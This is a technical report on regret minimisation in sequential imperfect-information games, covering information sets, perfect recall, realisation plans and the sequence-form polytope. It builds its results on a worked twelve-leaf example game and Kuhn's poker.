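# Regret minimisation in extensive-form games as online linear optimisation over realisation plans

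## Sequential games, strategies and regret

Regret minimisation is a way of learning to play a game by playing it many times. A player's regret is the difference between what the best single strategy, used in every round, would have earned and what the player actually earned. A good learning method makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero. This report concerns sequential games, in which players move in turn, chance may intervene, and some moves stay hidden. Poker is the standard example. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) set two regret-minimising algorithms against each other to compute a near-perfect strategy for two-player limit Texas hold'em. That game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points.

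The main obstacle to minimising regret in a sequential game is the number of strategies, which typically grows exponentially with the number of decisions. One way to avoid this problem is to represent each strategy as a fairly short vector, with the expected payoff a linear function of that vector, and then choose the vector using a general learning method called online linear optimisation.

### Game trees and information sets

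The extensive form of a sequential game is a tree. Play starts at the root and ends at a leaf, where each player receives a payoff. At every other node, either a player chooses a branch or chance selects one according to fixed, known probabilities. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* presents a three-card game small enough to analyse completely. Chance moves first, dealing one card to each of two players, with all six possible deals equally likely. The players then bet or pass, with one unit each already at stake.

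Information sets represent hidden moves. An information set is a group of nodes, all belonging to one player, that the player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. A player in Kuhn's game who holds the middle card does not know whether the opponent has the high card or the low one, so the two corresponding nodes lie in the same information set. The same moves must be available at both nodes, and the player must treat the nodes alike. A game has perfect information, as chess does, if every information set contains just one node.

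The definitions so far allow a player to forget, and perfect recall rules this out. A player has perfect recall if, for any two nodes in the same information set of that player, the paths from the root contain the same sequence of the player's own moves (Farina, 2023, *Game-Theoretic Decision Making in Imperfect-Information Games*). Moves at different information sets count as different, even if they share a name. If the sequences differed, a player who remembered them could tell the nodes apart, so the nodes would not belong in the same information set. A player with perfect recall may still never learn what the opponent did. Every game below has perfect recall unless stated otherwise. Without it, solving a game can become intractable (Sakos, 2025, *Lecture 13*).

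### The running example

The running example is a small game from von Stengel's lecture slides, *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*. It has two players, no chance moves and twelve leaves. Player 2 moves first, choosing a, b, c or d.

Player 2 opens with a, b, c or d, and d ends the game at once. After a, player 1 chooses between L, which ends the game, and R. After R, player 2 picks p or q, and player 1 then picks U or V without having seen player 2's choice. After b or c, player 1 chooses between C and D without knowing which of the two player 2 played. The game then ends if the opening was b. If it was c, player 2 picks s or t without having seen player 1's choice.

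| Opening by player 2 | Moves that follow | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a | L | 5 |
| a | R, p, U | 10 |
| a | R, p, V | 15 |
| a | R, q, U | 20 |
| a | R, q, V | −5 |
| b | C | 10 |
| b | D | 20 |
| c | C, s | 20 |
| c | C, t | 50 |
| c | D, s | 30 |
| c | D, t | 15 |
| d | none | 5 |

If the game is zero-sum, player 2's payoffs are the numbers in the table with the sign reversed. They are irrelevant to how player 1 should learn.

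Player 1's three information sets, named by their moves, are {L, R}, {U, V} and {C, D}. Player 2's three are the opening set {a, b, c, d}, then {p, q} and {s, t}. The game has perfect recall. Both nodes in {U, V} follow player 1's move R, both nodes in {s, t} follow player 2's move c, and player 1 has not moved before either node in {C, D}. The other information sets contain a single node each.

### Pure, mixed and behaviour strategies

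A pure strategy specifies one move at each of a player's information sets. Player 1 has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pure strategies, such as (L, U, C), and player 2 has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16.

In games with hidden moves, playing a predictable pure strategy can lower a player's payoff. Suppose play has reached R. An opponent who foresees U will pick p, giving player 1 a payoff of 10, and an opponent who foresees V will pick q, giving player 1 −5. If player 1 instead plays U with probability 2/3 and V with probability 1/3, the expected payoff is 35/3, or about 11.7, against either p or q, so the opponent gains nothing from knowing these probabilities.

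A player can randomise in two ways. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws one before the game begins and follows it to the end. A behaviour strategy gives each information set its own probability distribution over the moves available there, and the player draws a move when play reaches that set. In both cases the expected payoff is the sum, over all leaves, of the payoff at the leaf times the probability that play reaches it.

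Kuhn proved in 1953 that under perfect recall a player can achieve the same results with mixed strategies as with behaviour strategies. For every mixed strategy there is a behaviour strategy that reaches every leaf with the same probability, whatever the other players do, and the converse also holds. Suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin to choose between (L, U, C) and (R, V, D). The equivalent behaviour strategy plays L and R with probability 1/2 each, and C and D with probability 1/2 each. At {U, V} it always plays V, because player 1 gets there only when the coin has selected the strategy containing R. The mixed strategy correlates L with C and the behaviour strategy does not, but no single play of the game visits both {L, R} and {C, D}, so the leaf probabilities are the same. For the converse, Sakos constructs the mixed strategy by giving each pure strategy the product of the probabilities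 of its moves.

### Why listing pure strategies fails

A player with *d* information sets and *A* moves at each has *A*^*d* pure strategies (Kroer, 2022, *Lecture Note 6*), so the number grows exponentially with *d*. For Kuhn's simplified poker, von Stengel counts 13 information sets and 8,192 (2¹³) pure strategies. That figure does not seem to match the three-card game Kuhn published. Farina finds twelve information sets in that game, six for each player, which gives each player 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. Kuhn counted 64 for the second player but only 27 for the first, because he left out second-round instructions that the first player's own opening bet would make irrelevant.

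The rate at which the number of pure strategies grows matters more than the exact figure for such a tiny game. Leduc hold'em, a research test game with six cards and two betting rounds, has only 288 information sets, but Bowling and colleagues put the number of its pure strategies at more than 10⁸⁶. No computer can store a probability for each of them.

Kuhn's count includes redundant plans. In the running example, if player 1 chooses L, the choice between U and V never arises, so (L, U, C) and (L, V, C) are equivalent. A reduced pure plan specifies a move only at the information sets that the plan itself can reach. This leaves player 1 with six plans instead of eight, and player 2 with six instead of sixteen.

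The reduction leaves fewer pure strategies, but their number can still grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Consider a game from von Stengel in which player 2 opens with one of ℓ moves, and player 1, having seen the move, picks one of two replies. The tree has only 2ℓ leaves, but player 1 has 2^ℓ pure strategies. The reduction removes none of them, because player 1 cannot rule out any of the opening moves. This game could be solved one reply at a time, but von Stengel also describes trees that do not split into separate subgames, and in these the number of reduced strategies still grows exponentially in the square root of the number of nodes.

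### Repeated play and regret

Now suppose the players play the same game for *T* rounds, starting from the root each time. In round *t*, player 1 uses a strategy $\sigma^t$ and player 2 uses $\tau^t$ (the superscript is the round number), and player 1's expected payoff is $u(\sigma^t,\tau^t)$. With more than two players, $\tau^t$ denotes the strategies of all players other than player 1. Both players may base their strategies on everything they saw in earlier rounds. We do not assume that player 2 is rational, hostile or consistent.

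Player 1's regret after *T* rounds is

$$R^T=\max_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(\sigma,\tau^t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(\sigma^t,\tau^t).$$

The first sum is the total payoff player 1 would have received from the best fixed strategy, and the second is the total payoff player 1 received. Allowing mixed strategies in the maximum does not change its value, because a mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

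In four rounds of the running example, player 2 plays a and p in the first, a and q in the second, b in the third, and c and s in the fourth. Player 1 plays (L, C), then (R, V, C), then (R, U, C), then (R, U, D). The table compares the result with each of player 1's six reduced pure plans.

| Player 1's plan | Round 1: a, p | Round 2: a, q | Round 3: b | Round 4: c, s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
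| L, C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| L, D | 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| R, U, C | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| R, U, D | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| R, V, C | 15 | −5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| R, V, D | 15 | −5 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| As played | 5 | −5 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The best fixed plan, (R, U, D), would have earned 80. Player 1 earned 40, so the regret is 40, or 10 per round. Regret measures the shortfall from the best fixed plan, not from perfect play. A player who picked the best plan separately in each round would have earned 15 + 20 + 20 + 30 = 85, for a regret of −5. The comparison also holds player 2's moves fixed, although player 2 might well have reacted if player 1 had used (R, U, D) from the start.

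Payoffs in this game lie between −5 and 50, so regret can never exceed 55*T*, whatever the learning method. A method is called "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than *T*, so that any positive part of the average $R^T/T$ vanishes as *T* increases. Despite the name, total regret can keep growing. If the bound on regret were $55\sqrt{T}$, for example, average regret would be at most 5.5 per round after 100 rounds and 0.55 after 10,000.

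No deterministic choice of pure strategies can give such a guarantee against every opponent, so a no-regret player has to be able to randomise. Suppose player 2 always opens with a, player 1 always answers R, and player 2 can predict whether U or V will follow. Player 2 picks p against U and q against V. If player 1 plays U in *k* of the rounds, then playing V throughout would have earned 5*k* more, and playing U throughout would have earned 25(*T* − *k*) more. The larger of these two amounts is at least 25*T*/6 for every *k*, so the regret grows in proportion to *T*.

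### Online linear optimisation

Learning theorists study the same problem with the game stripped away. What remains is a set $\mathcal X$ of points in *n*-dimensional space, closed, bounded and convex (it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points). In each round *t*, three things happen:

1. The learner chooses a point $x^t$ in $\mathcal X$.
2. An adversary chooses a payoff vector $g^t$, subject only to a bound on its size. The choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.
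3. The learner receives the payoff $\langle g^t,x^t\rangle=\sum_i g^t_i x^t_i$ and sees the whole vector $g^t$, including the coordinates on which $x^t$ put no weight.

This is online linear optimisation: "online" because the learner must commit before seeing the payoff vector, and "linear" because the payoff is a linear function of the chosen point. Regret takes the same form as before:

$$R^T=\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle g^t,x\rangle-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle g^t,x^t\rangle.$$

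Kroer writes the formula in terms of losses, which reverses the signs and turns the maximum into a minimum. The quantity is the same.

The familiar case is the probability simplex,

$$\Delta_n=\{x\in\mathbb R^n:\ x_i\ge 0\ \text{for all } i,\ \ x_1+\dots+x_n=1\}.$$

A point $x^t$ of the simplex is a probability distribution over *n* options, $g^t_i$ is the payoff of option *i* in round *t*, and $\langle g^t,x^t\rangle$ is the expected payoff. The running example has this form if the options are player 1's six reduced pure plans. The payoff vectors are then columns of the table above, such as $g^1=(5,5,10,10,15,15)$ and $g^2=(5,5,20,20,-5,-5)$. Any no-regret learner for the simplex is therefore also a no-regret learner for this game.

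For Leduc hold'em the same construction would need a vector with an astronomical number of coordinates. Behaviour strategies are far shorter, with one probability for each move, but the expected payoff is not linear in them. If player 2 plays a and then p, and player 1 assigns probabilities $X_L$, $X_R$, $X_U$ and $X_V$ to the four moves, player 1's expected payoff is $5X_L+10X_RX_U+15X_RX_V$. This contains products of player 1's own probabilities. Realisation plans record those products directly, so the payoff is linear in them, and they are as short as behaviour strategies.

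## Realisation plans: non-negativity and consistency

Player 1's expected payoff against a and p, $5X_L+10X_RX_U+15X_RX_V$, is unsuitable for a linear learner because it contains products of variables. Many online learning methods can also handle concave payoffs, where the payoff halfway between two strategies is never below the average of their two payoffs, but this function is not concave either.

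Two strategies for player 1 show why. The first always plays L and would play U if it reached {U, V}, so it earns 5. The second plays R and then V, and earns 15. Averaging them move by move gives L, R, U and V probability 1/2 each, for a payoff of 2.5 + 2.5 + 3.75 = 8.75, which is less than the average payoff of 10. The averaged strategy plays R and then U with probability 1/4, although neither original strategy ever does. The first strategy never reaches U because it plays L, but averaging gives its choice of U the same weight as the second strategy's choice of V, which it does play. The remedy is to record a weight for each move that accounts for the player's own earlier moves.

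### Sequences and their weights

A sequence is the list of one player's own moves on the path from the root to some point in the tree. Player 1 has seven sequences in the running example: the empty sequence ∅, which comes before any move, then L, R, C, D, RU and RV. Player 2 has nine: ∅, a, b, c, d, ap, aq, cs and ct.

Perfect recall keeps this list short. Under perfect recall, exactly one sequence of the player's own moves leads to each information set *I*, called the parent sequence of *I* and written par(*I*). The parent sequence of {U, V} is R, while {L, R} and {C, D} both have the empty sequence as their parent. Each move belongs to a single information set, so the last move of a sequence identifies the whole sequence. A player therefore has one sequence for each move, plus the empty one. Von Stengel (1999) points out in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* that this is never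 more than the number of nodes in the tree.

A realisation plan assigns each sequence a weight, which is the product of the player's own probabilities for the moves in it. Let $X_m$ be the behaviour probability of move *m*, and let $x_m$ be the weight of the sequence that ends in *m*. For the longer sequences in the example we write out the whole name, so that

$$x_L=X_L,\qquad x_{RU}=X_RX_U,\qquad x_{RV}=X_RX_V.$$

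The empty sequence has weight 1 because a product with no factors equals 1. In the new variables, the payoff against a and p is $5x_L+10x_{RU}+15x_{RV}$, which no longer contains products of variables.

Suppose player 1 plays L with probability 0.5, U with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.3. Then R has probability 0.5, V has 0.6 and D has 0.7, and the realisation plan is

| Sequence | ∅ | L | R | C | D | RU | RV |
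|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The weight of RU is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the weight of RV is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Averaging works properly with realisation plans. In the earlier comparison, the plan for L has weight 1 on L and 0 on both RU and RV, and the plan for R followed by V has weight 1 on R and RV. Their average has weight 0.5 on each of L and RV, and 0 on RU. This is the plan of a player who chooses L or R with equal probability and always follows R with V, and it earns exactly 10.

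### The two conditions

Replacing products with new variables is only useful if a learner can tell which vectors really come from a strategy. Two conditions settle this. The first is non-negativity: no weight is below zero. The second is consistency: the empty sequence has weight 1, and at every information set the weights of the moves add up to the weight of the parent sequence,

$$x_\varnothing=1,\qquad \sum_{m\text{ at }I}x_m=x_{\mathrm{par}(I)}\quad\text{for every information set } I.$$

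For player 1 in the running example, consistency amounts to four equations:

$$x_\varnothing=1,\quad x_L+x_R=x_\varnothing,\quad x_C+x_D=x_\varnothing,\quad x_{RU}+x_{RV}=x_R.$$

With the sequences in the order ∅, L, R, C, D, RU, RV, von Stengel writes these equations compactly as $Ex=e$, where

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0&0&0\\-1&1&1&0&0&0&0\\-1&0&0&1&1&0&0\\0&0&-1&0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad e=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

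The matrix has one column for each sequence, one row for the empty sequence, and one row for each information set. Player 2's nine weights also satisfy four equations, because player 2 has three information sets.

The set of all vectors with $x\ge 0$ and $Ex=e$ is the sequence-form polytope. It is closed, bounded and convex, as online linear optimisation requires. Without perfect recall, an information set could have several parent sequences, so its consistency equation would have no single right-hand side.

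*Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel* (2026) describes the equations as network-flow constraints. This description works well at a single information set, where the parent sequence's weight is divided among the moves. It can mislead when several information sets share a parent. For example, the empty sequence has weight 1, but the weights of L and R sum to 1, and so do those of C and D. The weight isn't split between {L, R} and {C, D} because player 2's opening move determines which information set player 1 reaches, and player 1 needs a full probability distribution over the moves at each.

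### From a behaviour strategy to a plan and back

Every behaviour strategy produces a vector that meets both conditions. The weights are products of probabilities, so none is negative, and the empty product is 1. At an information set *I*, each sequence extends the parent sequence by one move, which means $x_m=x_{\mathrm{par}(I)}X_m$. Adding over the moves at *I* gives

$$\sum_{m\text{ at }I}x_m=x_{\mathrm{par}(I)}\sum_{m\text{ at }I}X_m=x_{\mathrm{par}(I)},$$

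because the probabilities at *I* sum to 1.

The converse takes slightly more work. Start from any vector *x* that meets both conditions, and define a behaviour strategy by division:

$$X_m=\frac{x_m}{x_{\mathrm{par}(I)}}\qquad\text{if } x_{\mathrm{par}(I)}>0.$$

If the parent weight is zero, any probability distribution at *I* works, such as the uniform one. Otherwise, the quotients $X_m$ are at least zero by non-negativity and sum to 1 by consistency, so the result is a behaviour strategy.

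We now check, one move at a time, that the strategy gives back the vector *x*. The weight of the empty sequence is 1 in both cases. Suppose that the products of the $X$'s agree with *x* up to the parent sequence of *I*. If the parent weight is positive, the product for a further move *m* is $x_{\mathrm{par}(I)}\cdot x_m/x_{\mathrm{par}(I)}=x_m$. If the parent weight is zero, the product is zero whatever probabilities we chose, and the weights $x_m$ at *I* are also zero because they are non-negative and sum to zero. The two vectors therefore agree on every sequence.

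In the worked plan, dividing the weight of RU by the weight of R gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, the probability of U that we started with. For L, R, C and D the parent weight is 1, so their weights equal their behaviour probabilities.

The arbitrary choice at zero parent weight means that several behaviour strategies can share a plan. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) credits this observation to Koller and Megiddo. If player 1 always plays L, then R, RU and RV all have weight zero, and the plan does not specify how player 1 would choose between U and V. This does not affect regret, because a player who follows the plan never reaches {U, V}. It would matter to someone who wanted sensible behaviour even after player 1 played R by mistake.

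The conversion from plans to behaviour strategies is also unstable when sequence weights are near zero. A plan with weight 0.001 on R and on RU differs very little from one with weight 0.001 on R and on RV, but the first always plays U after R and the second always plays V. A small change in a plan changes the expected payoff only slightly, but it can greatly change behaviour at information sets that the player rarely reaches.

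### What goes wrong without each condition

Each vector below, apart from the worked plan in the top row, breaks one requirement and meets all the others.

| ∅ | L | R | C | D | RU | RV | Requirement broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | None |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.3 | Non-negativity |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Consistency at {U, V} |
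| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Weight 1 on the empty sequence |

The vector with a negative weight satisfies all four equations, but division would give U a probability of 1.6 and V a probability of −0.6. If the learner could put 0.5 + *k* on RU and −*k* on RV, and player 2 played a and then q, the formula would give an apparent payoff of 5 × 0.5 + 20(0.5 + *k*) + 5*k* = 12.5 + 25*k*. This grows without bound as *k* increases, so there would be no best fixed vector in hindsight.

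When consistency fails at {U, V}, the weights count some probability twice. Against a and p, the leaves after L, U and V would each have probability 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The formula would give player 1 a payoff of 2.5 + 5 + 7.5 = 15, although a player who chooses L half the time can earn at most 10 against these moves.

The constraint $x_\varnothing=1$ fixes the scale of all the other weights. Doubling every weight violates only this constraint and preserves the balance at all three information sets. The worked plan earns 9 against a and p, so the doubled vector would appear to earn 18, which is more than any strategy can earn.

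### Mixed strategies and Kuhn's theorem

Mixed strategies have realisation plans too. For a mixed strategy, the weight of a sequence is the total probability of the pure strategies that prescribe every move in it. If $\mu(\pi)$ is the probability of pure strategy π, and $\pi_m$ equals 1 when π prescribes *m* and all the player's moves before it, and 0 otherwise, then

$$x_m=\sum_\pi \mu(\pi)\,\pi_m.$$

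A pure strategy is a behaviour strategy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so its plan meets the two conditions. The formula takes a weighted average of such plans. Averaging preserves both non-negativity and linear equations, so the result is a realisation plan.

This gives a short proof of the less obvious half of Kuhn's theorem, that a behaviour strategy can do whatever a mixed strategy can. We compute the mixed strategy's plan, then recover a behaviour strategy by division. For the coin toss between (L, U, C) and (R, V, D), the plan has weight 0.5 on each of L, R, C, D and RV, and weight 0 on RU. Dividing the weight on RV by the weight on R gives V probability 1 at {U, V}, so we get the same behaviour strategy as before.

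The proof also requires that two strategies with the same plan lead to the same results. The probability of reaching a node is a product of three factors: the weight of the player's own sequence there, the corresponding factor for the other players, and the chance probabilities on the path. Only the first depends on the player's strategy, so equal plans give equal probabilities at every node, whatever the others do. Game theorists call such strategies realisation equivalent.

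The converse also holds. If two strategies give different weights to some sequence, let the other players choose the moves that lead to a node following it. If every chance move on the path has positive probability, the two strategies reach that node with different probabilities. Von Stengel therefore states that two mixed strategies are realisation equivalent if and only if they have the same plan.

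Many mixed strategies can share one plan. Multiplying the behaviour probabilities of the worked example yields a mixture of all six reduced pure plans, with probability 0.15 on (L, C), 0.35 on (L, D), 0.06 on (R, U, C), 0.14 on (R, U, D), 0.09 on (R, V, C) and 0.21 on (R, V, D). Another mixture uses only four of them:

- 0.3 on (L, C)
- 0.2 on (L, D)
- 0.2 on (R, U, D)
- 0.3 on (R, V, D)

Both have weights 0.5 on L, 0.3 on C, 0.2 on RU and 0.3 on RV. In the mixture of four, player 1 never combines R with C, but no opponent could detect this, since no play of the game includes a choice at both {L, R} and {C, D}. The realisation plan omits exactly this undetectable correlation, so it can be much shorter than a list of probabilities for pure plans.

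### The corners are the reduced pure plans

A corner of a polytope is a point that is not the midpoint of two other points in it. The corners matter because a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at one of them. In the sequence-form polytope they are the plans whose weights are all 0 or 1. The running example has six:

| Reduced pure plan | ∅ | L | R | C | D | RU | RV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
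| L, C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L, D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R, U, C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R, U, D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R, V, C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R, V, D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each 0/1 plan is a corner. A sequence's weight is at most that of its parent, and the chain of parents ends at the empty sequence, which has weight 1, so every weight lies between 0 and 1. Now suppose that a 0/1 plan is the midpoint of plans *y* and *z*. Each of its weights is the average of the corresponding weights in *y* and *z*, and an average of two numbers between 0 and 1 can be 0 or 1 only if both numbers equal it. So *y* and *z* are the same plan.

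To prove that there are no other corners, take a plan with some weight strictly between 0 and 1. Somewhere along that sequence, at an information set *I* with positive parent weight, the player randomises between at least two moves. For each move *m* that has positive probability at *I*, let $x^{(m)}$ be the plan of a player who makes that move for certain at *I* and behaves as before everywhere else. Then

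$$x=\sum_{m\text{ at }I}X_m\,x^{(m)},$$

because a player with perfect recall moves at *I* at most once in any play, so no weight contains more than one factor from *I*. This makes *x* a weighted average of different plans, and therefore not a corner. Splitting the worked plan at {C, D}, for instance, gives 0.3 times the plan (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0.2, 0.3) plus 0.7 times the plan (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 1, 0.2, 0.3).

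We can keep splitting until only 0/1 plans remain, so every realisation plan is a weighted average of 0/1 plans. Farina states Kuhn's theorem in this form.

A 0/1 plan is the same thing as a reduced pure plan. If the parent sequence of an information set has weight 1, consistency requires exactly one move there to have weight 1. If the parent sequence has weight 0, every move there has weight 0. The plan therefore fixes one move at each information set that its own earlier moves allow the player to reach, and none elsewhere.

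The polytope in the running example is small enough to picture. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* keeps only the weights of sequences that end a player's moves, and recovers the rest by addition. Applied to player 1, this leaves L, RU, RV, C and D, with two equations:

$$x_L+x_{RU}+x_{RV}=1,\qquad x_C+x_D=1.$$

The weights of L, RU and RV range over a triangle, and those of C and D range over a line segment. Together they form a three-dimensional triangular prism with six corners and five faces. Any point in the prism is a weighted average of at most four corners, so player 1 never needs to mix more than four reduced pure plans.

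As a game grows, the number of corners can increase much faster than the number of faces. In the earlier game, player 2 opens with one of ℓ moves, and player 1 sees the move and picks one of two replies. Player 1 has 2ℓ + 1 sequences and ℓ + 1 equations, and the polytope is an ℓ-dimensional cube with 2ℓ faces and 2^ℓ corners. For ℓ = 30, there are 61 weights and 31 equations, but more than a billion corners. A learner that works with the weights and equations does not have to list the corners.

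Kuhn's three-card poker is a less extreme example. The first player has 13 sequences, a realisation plan must satisfy seven equations, and the corners of the set of realisation plans are the 27 plans Kuhn counted.

The short description depends on each information set having a fixed list of moves. Schwarz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets*, study games in which chance removes some moves each time, as dice do in backgammon. Writing such a game in the usual form requires a separate information set for every collection of moves that might remain. An information set with *k* moves can turn into as many as 2^*k* − 1 information sets, so the realisation plan can become exponentially long. Schwarz and colleagues show that shorter approximate descriptions exist if the availability of moves is independent across information sets.

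### Treeplexes and the origins of the sequence form

The sequence-form polytope is also called a treeplex, a term Hoda and colleagues introduced in *Smoothing Techniques for Computing Nash Equilibria of Sequential Games* (2010) to describe how the polytope is built from probability simplexes. *Theoretical and Practical Advances on Smoothing for Extensive-Form Games* (2017) gives a version of the definition with three rules. A simplex is a treeplex. A Cartesian product of treeplexes is a treeplex. Attaching a treeplex beneath a coordinate of an existing one, and scaling everything in the attached part by that coordinate's value, also produces a treeplex.

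To build player 1's polytope, we start with the simplex for {L, R}. Beneath R, we attach the simplex for {U, V}, scaled so that its two weights add up to $x_R$ instead of 1. We then take the Cartesian product of the result with the simplex for {C, D}. This gives the same set as the equations, except that it omits the constant weight on the empty sequence. Several learning algorithms use this construction to break a problem on the whole polytope into smaller problems on simplexes.

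Several authors arrived at the underlying idea independently. According to von Stengel's 1999 survey, the first was Romanovskii, who in 1962 turned a two-player zero-sum game into an equivalent matrix game whose strategies satisfy linear constraints. Yanovskaya relaxed the assumption of perfect recall in 1970. English-speaking researchers overlooked both papers for decades. In 1988, Selten defined strategy spaces and payoffs in terms of sequences to use their linearity, but was not trying to compute anything.

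Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. Their linear program described one player by the weights of sequences but still used pure strategies for the other, which could require exponentially many inequalities, so the algorithm generated inequalities only as it needed them. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, proposed the sequence form as a general description of games with perfect recall. It represents both players by sequences, so the numbers of variables and constraints in the linear program for a zero-sum game grow at most linearly with the number of nodes in the tree.

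### What a weight does and does not measure

A realisation weight is the probability that the player makes all the moves in a sequence, provided that the other players and chance always give the player the opportunity. The weights of a plan do not sum to 1, because these events overlap. In the worked plan they sum to 3.5.

Suppose player 2 opens with a, b, c or d with probability 1/4 each. Player 1 then reaches {L, R} with probability 1/4 and {C, D} with probability 1/2. For the worked plan, three different numbers belong to each move:

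| Move | Behaviour probability | Realisation weight | Probability that player 1 makes the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| U | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| V | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.075 |

Behaviour probabilities sum to 1 at every information set, whereas realisation weights sum to the weight of the parent sequence. The last column also includes player 2's moves. A single path through the tree has an even smaller probability. For example, if player 2 chooses between p and q with equal probability, play follows the path a, R, p, U with probability 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.025.

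The numbers in the last column correspond to what researchers in reinforcement learning call an occupancy measure. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which a single agent moves through a set of states and each action determines the probabilities of the next state. The occupancy $q_h(z,m)$ is the probability that at step *h* the agent is in state *z* and takes action *m*. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) describes the set of possible occupancy measures as a polytope. Besides non-negativity and an equation for the starting state, the constraints are

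$$\sum_m q_{h+1}(z,m)=\sum_{z',m'}q_h(z',m')\,P_h(z\mid z',m'),$$

where $P_h(z\mid z',m')$ is the probability of moving to state *z* after taking action *m*′ in state *z*′.

Occupancy measures closely resemble realisation plans. The expected loss is linear in the occupancy measure, and dividing the occupancy of each state-action pair by the total occupancy of its state recovers the agent's policy. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes that the policy can choose any action in a state with zero occupancy. Similarly, a player can use any probabilities at an information set whose parent sequence has weight zero.

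The transition probabilities *P* appear in the constraints on occupancy measures but not in those on realisation plans. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024), on decision processes with additional cost constraints, requires, among other conditions, that the transition probabilities implied by a valid occupancy measure match those of the environment. The sums in the constraints also differ, because a state in a decision process can have many predecessors and its equation adds up the flow from all of them, while an information set in a game with perfect recall has a single parent sequence.

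From player 1's point of view, player 2 is part of the environment. If player 2's strategy is fixed, the occupancy of a move equals its realisation weight times the probability that player 2 and chance make the moves needed to reach the information set. For U this is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, as in the table. But in repeated play, player 2 may change strategy every round, which changes the set of possible occupancy measures. If player 2 switches to always opening with d, player 1 never moves and every occupancy is zero. The set of realisation plans stays the same, so player 1 can choose from it before knowing what player 2 will do.

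## Why expected payoff is linear in each player's own plan

Once player 2's strategy for a round is fixed, player 1's expected payoff is a weighted sum of the coordinates of player 1's realisation plan, with weights that do not depend on the plan. The proof requires player 1 to randomise independently of everyone else and to have perfect recall.

### From leaves to an inner product

Let $u(z)$ be player 1's payoff at leaf *z*, and let $P(z)$ be the probability that play ends there. By definition, the expected payoff is

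$$\sum_z u(z)\,P(z),$$

however the players choose their moves.

As in the earlier proof of Kuhn's theorem, $P(z)$ is a product of one factor for chance and one for each player, provided that they randomise independently:

$$P(z)=c(z)\,p_1(z)\,p_2(z).$$

Here $c(z)$ is the product of the chance probabilities on the path, or 1 if the path has no chance moves, and $p_1(z)$ and $p_2(z)$ are the products of the players' own move probabilities.

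This factorisation fails if the players share a random signal, because their two realisation plans then no longer determine the expected payoff. Suppose both see the same coin toss before the game. On heads, player 2 plays a and q while player 1 plays R and U, for a payoff of 20. On tails, player 2 plays a and p while player 1 plays R and V, for a payoff of 15. The expected payoff is 17.5. If each player tossed a separate coin, each realisation plan would be the same, but play would reach each of the four leaves after R with probability 1/4, and the expected payoff would be (10 + 15 + 20 − 5)/4 = 10.

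Players may still react to earlier rounds, as long as their random choices within the current round are independent given what happened before it.

Player 1's moves on the path to *z* form a sequence $\sigma_1(z)$, so $p_1(z)$ equals a single coordinate of the realisation plan, $x_{\sigma_1(z)}$.

This argument requires player 1 to have perfect recall. Suppose player 1 forgot the choice between L and R, and faced {U, V} after either one. The move U would then end two sequences, LU with weight $X_LX_U$ and RU with weight $X_RX_U$, and no single coordinate for U could hold both weights. Giving each sequence its own coordinate would keep the payoff linear, but a behaviour strategy has only one probability for U, so its weights would have to satisfy $x_{LU}x_R=x_{RU}x_L$. This constraint is not linear, and the weights produced by behaviour strategies would no longer form a polytope. Player 2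 does not need perfect recall here, because $p_2(z)$ does not depend on player 1's plan.

It remains to collect the leaves that share the same sequence of player 1:

$$\sum_z u(z)\,c(z)\,p_2(z)\,x_{\sigma_1(z)}=\sum_\sigma g_\sigma x_\sigma=\langle g,x\rangle,\qquad g_\sigma=\sum_{z:\ \sigma_1(z)=\sigma}u(z)\,c(z)\,p_2(z).$$

The payoff vector *g* depends on the payoffs, on chance and on player 2's plan, but not on *x*, so the expected payoff is linear in *x*.

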